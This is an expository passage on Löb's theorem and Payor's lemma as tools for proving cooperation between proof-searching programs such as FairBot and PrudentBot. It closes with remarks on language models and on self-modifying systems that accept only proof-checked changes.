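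3. □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), from lines 1 and 2.
4. a ∧ b, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Here the self-trust statement in line 3 is true because of how we wrote the programs. If PA proves that both programs will cooperate, each will find the proof it needs and cooperate. The statement a ∧ b is much like Henkin's sentence.

Löb's theorem can also be used to prove mutual defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Two such programs both defect, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot. The proof is the one above with "cooperates" replaced by "defects".

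The two FairBots cooperate even if they search for proofs in incompatible theories, such as T₁, which adds PA's consistency to PA, and PA + □⊥, which adds PA's inconsistency. This works because PA alone proves that they cooperate, and both theories include PA. But a FairBot that uses PA + □⊥ can be exploited. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction will always defect, yet PA + □⊥ proves that it will cooperate, so this FairBot cooperates and gets nothing.

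FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- T₁ proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against the program that always cooperates, because that program cooperates with DefectBot too. PrudentBot needs the stronger theory, T₁, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves a falsehood, so this proof requires proving that PA is consistent, which T₁ can do and PA can't. Proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot also requires the consistency of PA, so PrudentBot would defect against itself if it used PA for both conditions.

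Demski regards this sensitivity as a serious weakness. If an agent is confident that both PA and T₁ are sound, its choice between them shouldn't matter much, but with Löb's theorem that choice can determine whether agents cooperate.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot can't run on a real computer because it may have to search infinitely many proofs. FairBotₖ is a version that searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. If k is 10, it won't find a proof of anything useful. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies do when k is very large. All either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

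Two copies cooperate once k is large enough. To prove this, Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a formula about the number k. In the simplest case, his theorem is:

If PA proves ∀k (□ₖp(k) → p(k)), then there is a number m such that PA proves p(k) for every k > m.

Here we assume that PA can write numbers in binary and use abbreviations, and that proving a proof exists doesn't take a vastly longer proof than the original. Critch thinks it reasonable to expect the length to grow only in proportion to the original's. The theorem then holds for length limits much smaller than k, as long as they grow faster than the logarithm of k.

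If p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ", PA proves the assumption directly from the program's code. So for large k, the copies cooperate.

For any particular k and P, PA can prove □ₖP → P by checking every string of up to k characters, just as it proves explicit reflection for each particular proof. Critch's theorem makes the stronger assumption that a single proof covers every k.

He follows Löb's argument, counting characters at each step. The fixed point is a formula L(k), equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than log k but more slowly than k. The argument eventually produces a proof in PA that L(k) holds for all large k. This proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular number only requires writing that number down, which takes about log k digits. For large k, the resulting proof of L(k) is therefore shorter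 than g(k) characters, so p(k) follows.

Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. They cooperate if each does so when it finds a proof that the other will, and if both limits are high enough, including an extra allowance for the length of the opponent's code. He also thinks such programs are a problem for *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it causes. No program can ever defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it, so neither of two FairBots can do better by defecting while the other cooperates. Yet that outcome seems available if they run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment, because neither printout affects the other.

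Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to have versions for limited proofs. But Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to establish this for every program of the same kind.

### Payor's lemma

Payor found a way for agents to cooperate without Löb's theorem. Critch published it in 2023, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. The lemma is:

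If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof of Löb's theorem has to construct the self-referential sentence L because P may have nothing to do with provability. The proof of Payor's lemma can use x in place of L because the lemma's assumption already connects x to the provability of x's self-trust statement.

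The proof doesn't use internal necessitation either. The lemma therefore holds for some notions of provability that don't obey Löb's theorem, such as Feferman's, under which PA proves □⊥ → ⊥ without proving ⊥. For ordinary provability, the lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem, because GL proves that □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent, so the two results have equivalent assumptions.

To apply the lemma, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x be "every member can prove x". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes the group as *trustworthy* if □x → x, meaning that if its members verify that they will all cooperate, they will. Suppose each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. Then they all cooperate if they can all prove this, which is the assumption of the lemma. By the lemma, they all cooperate. Critch estimates that this proof is about a third as long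 as one that first proves Löb's theorem.

A commenter on *Comparing Payor and Löb* compares the arrangement to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for a project only if enough others promise too. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally.

For two agents, one version of this strategy is equivalent to FairBot. In this version, the first agent cooperates exactly when it proves "if I provably cooperate, so does my opponent". Writing a and b for the two agents' cooperation, this is a ↔ □(□a → b). If a is true, it is provable, because it is equivalent to a statement that begins with a box. So □□a is also true, and together with □(□a → b) it gives □b. Conversely, □b implies □(□a → b), which implies a. So a ↔ □b, as Payor notes in the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, and the agent is as hard to exploit as FairBot.

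Another commenter there pointed out that if an agent could prove that there is no proof of its own cooperation, the rule's condition "if I provably cooperate" would be false, and the agent would cooperate whatever its opponent did. Payor replied that this never happens. By Löb's theorem, a consistent agent can't prove that there is no such proof.

Payor's lemma may be most useful for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski proved a probabilistic version in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* in 2023, although he was not yet satisfied that its assumptions were reasonable. In 2025 he still thought the lemma more promising than Löb's theorem for this purpose, but he had not found a general rule for making decisions with it.

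### Language models and verified changes

Löb's theorem applies to agents whose beliefs are closed under deduction, and today's language models don't meet that condition. A model can assert P and "if P, then Q" and still deny Q, and it can contradict itself between conversations. If we added all the consequences of everything it asserts, we would probably get every sentence, and Löb's theorem would be only trivially true of that collection. So a language model that asserts "whatever I prove is true" isn't thereby committed to believing everything, and the proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't show that two language models will.

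Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs that simulate each other are a more practical model of AI agents than programs that search for proofs. In an earlier design by Oesterheld, a program cooperates immediately with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating anything, so the process ends. Each program has to run its opponent's code but doesn't have to prove anything about it.

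The theorem is still relevant to a system that accepts changes to itself only if they come with a formal proof. Even an unreliable language model could write the changes and the proofs, as long as a simple program checks the proofs. The sentences the checker would accept are closed under deduction, even though the model's assertions are not.

Most changes to such a system don't require self-trust. To install a faster sorting program, the system needs a proof that the program sorts correctly, which PA can supply. It can even replace the checker if it has a proof that the new one accepts only proofs that the old one would have accepted. The obstacle appears when the system has to prove that every change it will ever accept is safe, because the checker then needs □P → P for changes that nobody has proposed yet. Payor's approach would require only a proof that each future change will come with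 its own proof. The designers would still have to decide whether to trust the theory that the checker uses.
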